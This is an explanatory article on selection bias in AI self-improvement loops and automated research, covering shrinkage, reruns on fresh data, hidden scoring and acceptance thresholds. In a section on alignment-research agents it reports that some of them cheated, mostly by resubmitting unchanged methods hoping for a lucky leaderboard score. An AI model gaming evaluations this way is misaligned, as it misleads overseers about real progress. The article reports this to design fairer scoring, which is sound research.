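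They also ran simulations based on a commercial testing platform, in which 82 percent of the variations had no effect. Shrinkage gave the most accurate estimates (by mean squared error) when there were few options, and resampling methods did better as the number grew. Resampling repeatedly draws artificial experiments from the original data to estimate how much selection inflates the winner's measured effect. Cross-fitting had the least bias with few options. It chooses a winner on one half of the data, estimates its effect on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. Shrinkage still has a weakness with few options, because the data give little information about how much the true effects vary, and it may remove much of an outstanding option's real advantage.

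### Shrinkage from a loop's own logs

Hu and Tang tested whether a self-improvement loop can correct its measured gains without more measurements. In their runs that scored every rewrite on held-out items, they estimated the noise from the candidates' answers to a small fixed set of the selection items. To calculate the reliability of the measured gains, they subtracted this noise from the spread of gains within each generation, using only data from the current and earlier generations. They then multiplied each winner's lead over its generation's average by that reliability.

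With 16 items, the winners' average lead was within 0.6 points of their held-out lead after shrinkage, and 5.0 points too high without it. Individual estimates were much less exact. The reliability calculated in a single run had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21, which is large for a quantity between zero and one. It was also too high where candidates barely differed, because the estimated true variance can't go below zero, so its errors don't cancel.

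The correction worked less well for a run's total gain. Hu and Tang shrank the lead of every change the loop had adopted, added up the results, and compared the total with the held-out gain. Each cell gives the average error, then the typical size of an error (the root mean square), in points.

| Estimate of the total gain | 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop's own scores | +10.8 / 15.5 | +6.1 / 9.0 | +1.8 / 4.7 |
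| After shrinkage | +0.7 / 10.7 | −0.7 / 7.6 | −1.4 / 5.3 |

With 16 items, shrinkage almost eliminated the average error, but partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled. In loops that adopted any improvement, the average error within a single model and task ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Shrinkage removed too much on TREC, where the first rewrites brought large real gains, and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K. When a selection set is reused, luck in the incumbent's score shifts the measured gains of all its challengers together, and this can't be detected from the differences between challengers. With 256 items, there was little inflation to correct, and shrinkage slightly increased the typical error.

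A typical error of 10.7 points is larger than the average true gain of 6.2 points in the 16-item runs. A developer could use the shrunken total to compare the average progress of many loops, but not to decide whether a particular loop had made any progress.

### Shrunken labels and rewards

These methods were designed to estimate the merit of options. The proposals below for using them to train a learner follow from the arithmetic, not from training trials.

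Shrinking the labels should help an outcome predictor trained only on winners, because the average label would then match the winners' average true effect. The predictor would still overestimate the effects of untested ideas of the same kind, because its training data would still contain only the best of each batch.

When the record is complete, shrinking the labels could make forecasts worse. A predictor that averages over similar ideas already averages out the noise in their results, so shrinking the labels first would correct for it twice. If one family of ideas is truly a point better than the rest and reliability is 0.2, the predictor would learn a difference of only 0.2 points. Shrinking would help a predictor that memorises individual results, which would then repeat the shrunken gains instead of the raw ones. A developer who doesn't know which kind of predictor they have could train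 it on raw and on shrunken labels, then compare both sets of forecasts with averages of repeated runs.

Weights are safer when some results rest on more runs than others. Let t² be the variance in true effects among ideas that the predictor can't tell apart. The most efficient weight for an average of n runs is then proportional to

1 / (t² + e²/n)

With t² = 1 and e² = 4, an average of four runs should count 2.5 times as much as a single run, and an average of sixteen runs 4 times as much. Weighting by the number of runs alone would give a few heavily tested ideas too much influence, because even an exact measurement of one idea is an imperfect guide to similar ideas.

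A lab could also adapt experiment splitting by running some of its ideas on two seeds and training a model to predict the second result from the first result and a description of the idea. The model could learn to shrink a large gain less for one family of changes than for another.

In reinforcement learning, multiplying every reward difference by the same reliability is equivalent to taking smaller steps. If the algorithm also divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, the multiplication has no effect. Shrinkage would matter if the developer dropped that division and estimated reliability separately for different groups or kinds of task. In the earlier example, one of eight equally good ideas scored one problem higher by luck. If the results on every other problem were the same for all eight, the item-level noise estimate accounts for all the measured variance. The estimated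 reliability is then about zero, and the lucky idea gets almost no additional reward instead of the largest reward in the group. An estimate from eight ideas is very rough, so a developer would probably want to pool similar groups.

Shrinkage does not help a learner that trains repeatedly on a stored table of equally noisy single runs, because the same idea stays at the top of the table. Someone has to run the experiments again to change that.

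## Rerunning winners on fresh seeds and data

A holdout rerun measures a chosen candidate again on seeds or data not used to choose it. Unlike shrinkage, it requires no assumption about how true effects are distributed, but it takes more experiments.

### Why the winning score doesn't count

A candidate wins partly because the noise in its original run was favourable. Rerunning it with a new seed and new test items brings fresh noise, which had no influence on the choice and averages zero. The expected score in the new run is therefore the candidate's true effect, no matter how many other candidates it beat.

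Averaging a winner's old score with its new ones includes some of the luck in the old score. In the sixteen-candidate example, the winner's old score averages 3.96 points, while its true effect is 0.79. New runs alone also average 0.79, but the average of the old score and one new score is about 2.4. Even with three new runs, the average of all four scores is 1.6, twice the true effect.

A single new run gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 2 points, while shrinking the original score gives a typical error of 0.9 points if the prior is right. A developer who doesn't trust the prior needs five new runs to match that accuracy. One who does trust it can combine the shrunken score with the new runs. The baseline also needs new runs, because if its original score was unluckily low, every rerun of the winner will seem to confirm the gain.

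Chen and Feng (2026), in *MedForge-RSI*, took a model that detects AI-edited medical scans, kept its weights fixed, and let it write notes and image-analysis tools for itself over 20 rounds, each with 40 new labelled images to learn from. They tried dozens of versions of this procedure. The best reached 87.0 percent accuracy on 200 test images, compared with 79.5 for the unmodified model. When they reran that version with two new streams of labelled images, it scored 76.5 and 74.5.

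Chen and Feng report the average of all three runs, 79.3, and conclude that this version is no better than the unmodified model. But that average includes the winning run, and the two fresh runs average 75.5, four points below the unmodified model. Two runs are too few to show that the procedure does harm, but they give no sign that it helps.

A second version, in which the model reviews its mistakes from three perspectives, scored 86.5, then 81.5 on a fresh run. Chen and Feng report the average of 84.0 as a real improvement of 4.5 points. The fresh run alone shows an improvement of 2.0 points, which chance could easily produce on 200 images.

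The lucky run also inflates Chen and Feng's estimate of how much it helps to test each proposed change before accepting it. When a bug disabled that test, the version finished at 69.5. With the test working, it later reached 87.0, so they credit the test with 17.5 points. The average of the fresh runs is only 6.0 points above 69.5, which is itself the result of a single run.

### New seeds, new items and new tasks

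Chen and Feng also scored the notes and tools from the winning run on 2,000 new images. Accuracy was 85.4 percent, compared with 76.5 percent for the unmodified model, so the gain was at least as large as on the original 200 images. The run had produced a better detector, but the procedure did not do so reliably. A hospital choosing a detector would mainly need the result on new images. A researcher deciding whether to use the procedure again would mainly need the results of the new runs, as would a model learning research judgment, because it has to predict whether an idea will work the next time someone tries it.

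In the sixteen-candidate example, suppose half of each candidate's noise variance comes from the training seed and half from how well the test items happen to suit it. The winner's measured gain then contains, on average, 0.8 points of merit, 1.6 points of luck with the seed and 1.6 points of luck with the items. A rerun on fresh seeds can correct for the seed luck, and fresh test items can correct for the rest.

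| Rerun of the winner | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| None (original score) | 4.0 |
| New seeds, same items | 2.4 |
| Same trained model, new items | 2.4 |
| New seeds and new items | 0.8 |

Retraining on more seeds makes the 2.4 in the second row more precise but does not bring it closer to 0.8. In the third row, 2.4 is the right answer for someone who will use that particular trained model, because the effect of its lucky seed is fixed in its weights.

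New test items must not overlap with the training data. Chen and Feng found that 145 of the 200 images in one of their other test sets had come from the detector's training data, which inflated every version's score on that set.

New tasks test whether a gain extends beyond the original problem. A change can help on one benchmark and do nothing on another, so a drop on a new task doesn't show that the original gain was luck.

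### How to spend 64 runs

Suppose a lab can afford 64 runs, true effects have a standard deviation of one point, and each run has two points of noise. With Hu and Tang's selection formula, the winner fares as follows:

| Candidates | Runs each | True effect | Measured gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1.05 | 5.24 | 4.19 |
| 32 | 2 | 1.19 | 3.58 | 2.39 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
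| 8 | 8 | 1.16 | 1.74 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.92 | 1.15 | 0.23 |

Of the five plans, testing 16 candidates with four runs each finds the best winner. Testing 64 candidates once each finds a winner that is only 0.2 points worse, but its measured gain is five times its true effect. If the lab tests only four candidates, it can measure each very accurately but is less likely to have a really good one among them. The best plan depends on the noise. If each run had only half a point of noise, 64 single runs would find the best winner.

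The lab can do better by looking at some results before deciding which candidates to rerun. It could run 48 candidates once, then run the best four another four times each, which also takes 64 runs. If it picks the candidate with the highest average over the new runs, the winner is worth about 1.4 points. The single runs are enough to discard most of the weak ideas, so the repeats go to the few that might win.

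This second choice is also subject to the winner's curse. The chosen candidate's four new runs average about 2.2 points, which overstates its merit by about 0.8, because the lab used those runs to choose among the four finalists. To get an unbiased estimate, the lab has to measure the final winner again, which it could do by screening 44 candidates instead of 48 and using the four runs it saves. The winner's merit would still be about 1.4 points, and the last four runs would estimate it with a standard error of one point.

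Some systems already test promising candidates more extensively. Hu and Tang note that GEPA tries a new instruction on a small batch before scoring it on the full validation set, and that the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, tests new versions on progressively larger sets of tasks. These methods save computing time, but researchers still need to check the final scores on unused data.

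### Reruns in a training record

Reruns can introduce a new bias into the records a model learns from. If a lab keeps only winners, it should replace each winner's original score with its fresh one. If it keeps every result, replacing only the winners' scores makes the recorded average too low, because it removes the winners' good luck but not the losers' bad luck. In the sixteen-candidate example, replacing the winner's score lowers the batch average by 0.2 points.

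The damage is greater when some ideas are more volatile than others. In the earlier example of two families, every idea truly added one point, with one point of noise in the steady family and three in the volatile family. If the lab reruns every idea that measures above three points and replaces the old score with the new one, the recorded gains will average 0.95 points for the steady family and 0.04 for the volatile family. Training only on high scores favoured volatile ideas, but a model trained on this record would learn to avoid them, even though they are just as good as the steady ones.

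Keeping the original score and adding each rerun as a separate record avoids the problem. Luck averages zero across the original scores of all the ideas, and it also averages zero across the new scores. A developer estimating how good a winner is should ignore its original score, but that score should stay in the complete record used to train a predictor.

### Fixed and hidden scoring during a search

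Rerunning the winner after a search corrects its score, but by then lucky scores may already have steered the search toward poor ideas. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tried to make the scores more trustworthy during the search. Their agents write programs for 30 machine learning competitions, and a central controller picks promising programs for the agents to modify or combine. In earlier systems, agents split the data themselves and reported their own validation scores, so a program could rank highly because of an easy validation set or a bug in its scoring code.

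The new protocol splits the labelled data once. Agents train their programs on 80 percent of it. The controller scores every program on another 10 percent, whose labels the agents never see, and uses the last 10 percent only to choose the final submission.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that the protocol raised the agents' average percentile rank on the competition leaderboards by 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 points after 72. The gains are slightly larger when calculated from the averages in their results table. With the protocol, the agents' average percentile rank was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. Without it, the average was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72, so the extra two days brought no improvement.

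In 2025, Toledo and colleagues found that long searches could end with worse test results, and they attributed this to programs fitting the validation data too closely (overfitting). Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute it to noisy evaluation instead. If the search had overfitted programs to the 10 percent of data it used for scoring, choosing the final program by those scores should have given worse test results than choosing it by scores on another 10 percent that the search had not used. The difference was marginal, and test results kept improving with either choice.

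This is good evidence that memorising the scoring data was not a serious problem under the new protocol. It is weaker evidence about why the older systems declined, because the protocol fixed the split, hid the labels, took scoring away from the agents and separated the final choice from the search, all at once. The separate final choice seems to have added little, since choosing by the search scores worked almost as well. The experiment can't show how much of the remaining gain came from each of the other three changes.

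Using the same split for every program should reduce the winner's curse, because an easy or hard set of items then affects them all. Outside scoring deals with bugs and dishonest reports. Neither change removes luck from the training seed.

A small gap remained, since choosing each final program by its score on the competition's test data would have raised the average rank by about four more points. Some of that gap is probably also a winner's curse, because the program with the highest test score is likely to have been lucky on the test items.

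### Checking a loop on unused items

The same idea works on a smaller scale in the loops that rewrite their own instructions. Hu and Tang scored two instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. One was the starting instruction, and the other was the instruction in use after 19 generations. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection items uses to score its candidates.

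The audit removed the average bias in the loop's reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, while shrinkage cut it only to 10.7. But 5.7 points is still about as large as a typical gain in these loops. Since the error falls with the square root of the number of items, measuring a gain to within two points would take about 500 items.

An audit measures progress without improving the loop's choices. Hu and Tang also tested select-then-confirm, a rule meant to improve those choices. The loop picks the best candidate on half of its selection items and adopts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. Across 32 pairs of runs with 16 items, loops with this rule finished 1.6 points below loops that adopted any improvement (standard error 1.2). The rule did worst with the 7-billion-parameter model on TREC, the question-sorting task, where it lost all eight pairs,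 by 6.4 points on average.

One likely reason is that the halves are small. Suppose two instructions give different results on a fifth of all questions, and the new one is truly five points better. On eight fresh items, it beats the incumbent only 46 percent of the time, partly because ties are common. An instruction that is five points worse wins 22 percent of the time. The rule therefore blocks many harmful changes, but also more than half of the good ones. It also leaves only eight items for choosing the candidate.

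The other likely reason is that the loop uses the same two halves in every generation, so the confirmation half soon becomes a second selection set.

### How a holdout wears out

A held-out set gives an unbiased score only while its results don't influence anyone's choices. Suppose a lab runs ten separate searches, checks each winner on the same held-out set and publishes the one that scores best there. If the ten winners are equally good and their held-out scores have independent noise with a standard deviation of one point, the published score will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

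The problem gets worse when someone uses held-out scores to build the next candidate. Imagine a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and 100 answer sheets filled in at random. The best sheet will score about 54 percent. Now suppose someone reverses all the answers on every sheet that scores below 50 percent, then takes a majority vote of the 100 sheets on each question. The combined sheet will score about 60 percent on this test, but the same method would score only about 50 percent on new questions. Each score gives a little information about the correct answers, and the majority vote combines the information from all 100.

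An agent that sees its held-out score after every experiment can overfit to the held-out set without intending to. Hu and Tang cite 2015 work by Dwork and colleagues, and by Blum and Hardt, that sets limits on how much overfitting reusing held-out data can cause. The simplest precaution is to look at the held-out set rarely and replace it once its results have affected a decision.

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to make better use of a limited supply of unused items. After tuning, the developer freezes a shortlist of instructions and takes a pool of items not used in tuning. The developer randomly splits the pool in half, uses one half to set each instruction's weight, and scores the weighted mixture on the other half. The developer repeats this over ten splits and averages the results, so that every item is used for both weighting and scoring, but never for both in the same split.

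They tried this on mathematics and law questions with eleven models and two tuning methods. The winner's score on the whole pool was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method. The reference value is close to the average of the whole shortlist, because their settings give an instruction that scores 35 percent only 5 percent more weight than one that scores 30. Part of the gap is therefore the best instruction's real advantage over an average one rather than luck.

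Another method in their comparison gives a better estimate of how much luck raised the winner's score. It picks the single best instruction on one half of the pool, scores it on the other half and averages over the splits. The winner's score on the whole pool was only 0.7 to 0.9 points above this average. A small part of that difference is a real loss, because choosing with half the items gives slightly worse choices.

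### Alignment recipes found by Claude agents

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, checked their research agents' findings on several kinds of unused data. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Each method trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and a shared leaderboard ranked the results. The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each behaviour. The winning methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

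For each behaviour, Chen and colleagues held back one more benchmark that the agents never saw. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten behaviours. If the winners had been no better than the untrained models, the chance of this happening all ten times would have been about one in a thousand.

Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method with the best held-out score for each behaviour for further tests. Choosing by that score made it a biased estimate of how well the chosen methods worked, so they tested these methods with Petri, an automated audit in which another model invents scenarios and holds conversations of up to five turns. Nobody had used Petri's results to choose the methods. Models trained with the chosen methods behaved better than the untrained models for almost every behaviour and conversation length. The methods kept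 their advantage when applied to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The winners therefore held up as improvements over no training, but the evidence that they were better than other methods on the leaderboard is weaker. For two behaviours, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking, on a scale where lower scores are safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. A winner's curse would produce this pattern if the methods in the top half differed little in merit. The benchmark scores could also reflect something the audit doesn't measure, and four methods per behaviour are too few to tell these explanations apart.

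Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' methods with 30 ideas from experienced researchers. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours the researchers worked on. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents' best score is the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so it overstates how well the method works. The researchers also had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results. Rerunning each winning agent method on several new seeds would remove the selection bias, but not the agents' advantage of being able to revise.

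Winners did much worse on new tests when the agents had optimised a single benchmark. One team of agents worked only on a benchmark for prompt injection. When Chen and colleagues retrained the team's winning method, it closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0 percent on a second and −11.9 percent on a third, where it made the model slightly worse. All three results came from the same retrained model, and the differences are far too large to be explained by chance in which test items were used. The gain was specific to one benchmark, so rerunning the method on that benchmark would have kept confirming it.

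Some of the agents learned to exploit noise deliberately. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score. One agent called resubmitting "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. If a leaderboard ranked every method by its average over a fixed number of runs, agents would gain nothing by resubmitting an unchanged method.

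## How strong a result must be before it counts

A lab can also set a replication threshold, which means it acts on a result only if the result is large enough or someone has repeated it often enough. The right threshold depends on how noisy the experiment is and how often ideas of that kind work.

### The best threshold for one decision

Suppose a lab has tested one change and must adopt it or keep the old version. It gains on average by adopting whenever the change's expected true effect is positive. For a measured gain of x, the shrinkage formula turns that condition into

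μ + h²(x − μ) > 0

Dividing by h² and rearranging gives x > μ − μ/h². Since 1/h² equals 1 + e²/s², this simplifies to

x > −μe²/s²

Hu and Tang derive this rule for both a single change and the best of a batch, assuming independent errors. If ideas have zero effect on average, the threshold is zero and the lab should keep whatever scores better. If they lose one point on average, with s = 1 and e = 2, the threshold is 4 points. If they gain one point on average, the threshold is −4, so the lab should adopt even a change that measured up to 4 points worse than the old version.

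The threshold can change sign within a single search. In Hu and Tang's pilot runs on TREC with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, first rewrites of the one-sentence instruction gained an average of 5.6 points (standard deviation 8.6), while later rewrites lost an average of 9.4 (standard deviation 7.1). With 16 items, the noise in these loops is around eight points, so the formula gives a threshold of about −5 points for first rewrites and 12 for later ones.

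A good threshold mostly prevents losses. When changes lose a point on average, keep-if-better adopts 33 percent of them and loses 0.17 points per change tested. The 4-point threshold adopts 1.3 percent and gains only 0.002 points per change tested. Running each change four times lowers the threshold to 1 point and raises the gain to 0.025 points per change tested, which is about three times as much gain per run.

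If adopting a change has drawbacks equivalent to losing c points, its expected effect must exceed c, and the threshold for the observed result becomes c + (c − μ)e²/s². With μ = 0 and the same noise, drawbacks equivalent to half a point raise the threshold from zero to 2.5 points.

### What a significance level leaves out

Most researchers use a significance test instead. With a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, they accept a change only if a change with no effect would score at least that well no more than 5 percent of the time. With two points of noise, the threshold is 1.645 × 2, or about 3.3 points, and it doesn't depend on how often such ideas work.

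| Average effect of proposals | Best threshold | Expected true effect of a change that measures 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −4 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| −1 | 4 | −0.1 |
| −2 | 8 | −0.9 |

The test is too strict in the first two rows and too lenient in the last two. When the proposals' effects average zero, the test yields only a third of the gain from keep-if-better, because it rejects so many real improvements.

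The 5 percent is the chance that a useless idea passes, which is easy to mistake for the share of accepted ideas that are useless. If 5 ideas in 100 help and the test detects half of those, it accepts on average 2.5 good ideas and nearly 5 of the 95 useless ones, so about two-thirds of the accepted ideas are useless.

A threshold also makes the results that pass it more inflated. Suppose the proposed changes have an average true effect of zero. Changes adopted under the keep-if-better rule have an average measured effect of 1.8 points and an average true effect of 0.4. For changes that pass the 3.3-point test, those averages are 4.3 and 0.9. The stricter rule picks better changes, but it raises the average overstatement from 1.4 points to 3.4. A change with a true effect of one point can pass only if noise makes its measured effect more than three times as large.

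### Testing many candidates, many times

The stated error rate applies to one candidate, chosen before the test and measured on fresh items. If a loop makes sixteen useless changes and tests only the highest-scoring one at the 5 percent level, it has a 56 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of accepting a useless change, assuming the errors are independent. Dividing the level by sixteen brings that chance back to about 5 percent but raises the threshold for acceptance from 3.3 points to 5.5.

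Checking a single candidate repeatedly as results arrive causes a similar problem. Suppose someone applies an ordinary two-sided 5 percent test at five equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result. A useless change then passes 14 percent of the time, and with unlimited checks it eventually passes.

Reusing test items is harder to correct for. If a selection set happens to favour long instructions, every long instruction has the same advantage, so many tests can be wrong for the same reason. The loop also writes new candidates in response to earlier scores, so the candidates are no longer independent of the items. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests requires knowing that number in advance, and in an open-ended loop it isn't known. Shawn objects that such corrections also make a loop miss real gains.

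### Evidence as a bet

PACE, the acceptance test that Shawn proposes, solves the problem of repeated checks. It runs the old and new versions on the same items and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, for each remaining item, bets half the current stake on the new version. The stake is multiplied by 1.5 if the new version wins and halved if the old one does. PACE accepts the change once the stake reaches 20.

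If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair, and the expected stake never exceeds 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most one in twenty, since otherwise a bettor who stopped at 20 would have an expected stake above 1. This holds no matter how often anyone checks the stake, so PACE can stop as soon as it reaches 20. For a significance level of α, the required stake is 1/α.

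The guarantee covers each candidate separately. A run that tests 100 useless candidates could still accept five of them on average. The guarantee also doesn't cover picking the best of a batch before the test, or writing candidates in response to the test items.

Shawn tried PACE in the experiment with a harmful sentence planted in the starting instruction. With a 3-billion-parameter model and five seeds, PACE adopted only the change that removed the sentence. Accuracy rose by 74 points, with a standard deviation of 4 across seeds. Keep-if-better gained 54 points with a standard deviation of 30, because harmful changes spoiled some of its runs. The difference in average gain is within the seed noise, but PACE's gains varied much less. In the setting with no large improvement to find, keep-if-better adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE adopted fewer than one.

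These trials support testing in general more than PACE's betting method, since an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did as well as PACE on the planted improvement. That improvement was also very large. When Shawn made the planted sentence milder, so that removing it was worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average. Keep-if-better gained all 18, though 17 percent of the changes it adopted did harm.

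PACE's fixed bet makes it miss smaller improvements even when data are plentiful. Suppose two instructions give different results on a fifth of all questions, and the new one wins 60 percent of those, which makes it truly four points better. A loss shrinks the stake by a larger factor than a win grows it, so the new instruction has to win about 63 percent of the time before the stake tends to grow. At 60 percent it tends to shrink, and PACE accepts the change less than half the time even with unlimited questions. Betting a fifth of the stake would let it grow, but reaching 20 would typically take about 150 questions on which the two instructions differ, or 750 questions in all.

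Hu and Tang tried a betting test that adjusts its bets to earlier results. In three exploratory runs on TREC with 64 items, it adopted three changes in total, none of them harmful, and gained 16.0 points. Keep-if-better adopted 13 changes and gained 17.8 points. With 16 items, the betting test adopted no changes and so gained nothing, while keep-if-better gained 15.8 points.

### Acceptance rules over whole runs

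The pre-registered study compared keep-if-better with two stricter rules over 20 generations. One was McNemar's test at the 5 percent level, which counts the items each version wins and calculates how likely such a lopsided count would be if every item were a coin toss. The other, a calibrated gate, adopted the candidate with the highest expected true effect if both that effect and the candidate's measured gain were positive. Hu and Tang took the gate's μ and s from pilot runs of the same model and task, with separate values for the first generation and later ones. The table shows real gains in points, averaged over eight runs.

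| Model and task | Items | Keep-if-better | McNemar's test | Calibrated gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 16 | 13.7 | 6.3 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 16 | 14.0 | 1.8 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 16 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 16 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −4.3 |
| 1.5B, TREC | 64 | 18.5 | 14.6 | 20.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 64 | 19.8 | 13.6 | 15.8 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 64 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 64 | −1.1 | 2.7 | −1.9 |

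With 16 items, using McNemar's test gave up 7.4 points on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. Three changes passed in those sixteen runs. To pass, a new instruction must win at least five items if it loses none, and more if it loses any. Two versions that differ on a fifth of questions will differ on only about three items in sixteen, so passing is usually impossible. PACE would require at least eight wins. On Banking77, where most rewrites do harm, no change passed McNemar's test in eight runs, which avoided the small loss under keep-if-better.

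With 16 items, the calibrated gate finished 2.1 points below keep-if-better on average (standard error 1.1), a difference that chance could explain. The gate's clearest failure was on GSM8K, where its estimates of μ and s came from a single pilot run.

Yet the same kinds of rule had done well on single decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Hu and Tang replayed decisions from earlier runs, drawing fresh test items for each one. With 16 items, keep-if-better lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, while McNemar's test raised it by 0.06, PACE by 0.02 and the calibrated gate by 0.28. The gate helped mainly by adopting changes in 8 percent of decisions instead of 44 percent. About 59 percent of the changes it adopted still did harm. With 128 items, keep-if-better gained 0.50 points per decision, about as much as McNemar's test, and the gate gained 0.66.

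Fresh items are probably one reason the results differ. A real loop reuses its items, so the incumbent's lucky score already acts as a hidden threshold (lock-in), and adding an explicit threshold may make the loop too cautious.

The replay also gives every decision equal weight, but in a real run some matter far more than others. With these models on TREC, 38 to 54 percent of keep-if-better's final gain came from the first generation. A rule that avoids many small losses late in the run can still do badly if it rejects the large early gain. Later rewrites then also start from a worse instruction. The formula for the best threshold does not account for this, since it maximises the gain from one decision at a time.

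The gate may also have become too strict after rejecting a good first rewrite. From the second generation on, its threshold was based on the assumption that most rewrites do harm, even if the loop still had its one-sentence instruction and was as easy to improve as before. In the TREC example, a first rewrite that measured six points better would pass easily, but one generation later the same rewrite would fall well short of the 12-point threshold. Hu and Tang did not test these explanations separately.

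Calibration is also less useful when the pilot runs don't match the task. In the replayed decisions, estimates from the other model on the same task still helped the gate. When the estimates came from another task, the gate still avoided most of keep-if-better's losses on small sets, but it was no better than McNemar's test.

### Rules already in use

In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) apply a threshold only after the search has ended. Their language-model agent tunes the training of neural networks that steer spacecraft. To measure seed noise, they train a baseline configuration ten times. They then retrain the agent's leading configurations on ten new seeds. They credit a gain only if the new average beats the baseline's by at least two standard deviations of that noise. For one task, the configuration must also meet a safety requirement on every seed.

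On a rendezvous task, the baseline missed its target by 4.04 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.26. The agent's configuration missed by 0.10 metres on the new seeds, which is 15.0 standard deviations better. On a docking task that required the spacecraft to avoid a forbidden zone, the margin was 5.2 standard deviations. The best docking configuration also changed on the new seeds. The configuration with the best single run scored 0.33 in that run (lower is better) but averaged 0.61 on the new seeds, while a larger network averaged 0.38 and varied much less.

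A threshold of two standard deviations of seed noise is strict. With ten runs on each side, it equals about 4.5 standard errors of the difference between the averages. A configuration that is truly better by one standard deviation would pass only about 1 percent of the time, although ten runs would usually give good evidence that it helps. More seeds would make the averages more precise but would not lower the threshold, so the rule suits a lab that wants only large gains.

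Passing the threshold also doesn't show that every edit helped. Jain and Linares undid the agent's edits one at a time and found that only two, more example flights and longer training, mattered for docking. On the rendezvous task, four edits seemed useless individually, but undoing all four raised the error from 0.10 to 0.19 metres. A learner trained on a success-or-failure label for each edit would miss this combined effect.

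As of February 2025, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, required entrants to do enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that their recipe's average loss was no higher than 3.28 (Jordan, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*). That takes about 22 runs if the recipe's average loss is below 3.28 by half the standard deviation between runs. A later track lets entrants change only the optimizer and related settings, and counts training steps instead of minutes. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that entries there must also clear a statistical noise floor, so that nobody can win by picking lucky seeds.

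Agents put more pressure on such rules because they can try so many recipes. Prime Intellect let two coding agents make about 10,000 runs on this track, and the agents cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. If an agent fully tested 100 recipes whose true average was exactly on the target, we would expect one to pass at p < 0.01 by chance. The p-value is also meaningless if an entrant leaves out the unlucky runs. Removing components from the best recipe and retuning some settings saved about 20 steps, so some components the agent had kept were harmful.

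A minimum margin gives some protection against small gains that come from luck. Parameter Golf, a contest that OpenAI ran in 2026 for models that fit in 16 megabytes, required a new record to improve the loss by at least 0.005 and to show p < 0.01. Many entrants used coding agents, and OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* says the agents made speculative ideas much easier to try.

### Strict thresholds in genetics

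Geneticists adopted a much stricter standard after many reported links between single genes and diseases failed to replicate. A genome-wide association study tests a million or more places in the genome for a link with a trait. Geneticists usually require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million, and look for the same link in a separate group of people.

This threshold lies about 5.45 standard errors from zero. Under the normal model, a variant with a true effect of four standard errors passes it 7 percent of the time. When it does, its measured effect averages 5.9 standard errors, so a second study of the same size should find an effect about a third smaller. For a true effect of six standard errors, the expected drop is only 7 percent. Even a very strict threshold leaves the estimates inflated, which is one reason to replicate.

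The standard suits genetics because the list of tests is fixed in advance and a larger study can find the variants that an earlier one missed. In an improvement loop, the choice of the next experiment depends partly on earlier results, so a missed improvement can change everything that follows. To predict a trait, geneticists often combine many variants, including weak ones below the threshold, into a score that weights each by its estimated effect. These scores can predict better than scores built only from the variants that pass.

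### Thresholds in a training record

A lab that trains a model on its results faces the same choice. It could train only on gains that pass a significance test, which removes most lucky results. But if true effects average zero with a standard deviation of one point, and the noise has a standard deviation of two points, only 7 percent of results pass, and the test discards about 81 percent of the ideas truly worth a point or more.

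Among results that pass the threshold, the size of the gain is a poor guide to which ideas are better. Suppose one family of ideas averages no effect and another averages a gain of one point. Among results above 3.3 points, the measured gain averages 4.3 points for the first family and 4.5 for the second, so a predictor trained on these gains would barely distinguish them. A model trained to imitate the successes would do better, because ideas from the second family pass the threshold about twice as often.

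Keeping the failures preserves more information, even if the lab records only whether each idea passed. But the lab needs about three times as many experiments to detect the difference between the two families equally reliably if it compares their pass rates instead of their average measured gains, because the threshold treats a gain of 3.2 points and a loss of 5 as the same result.

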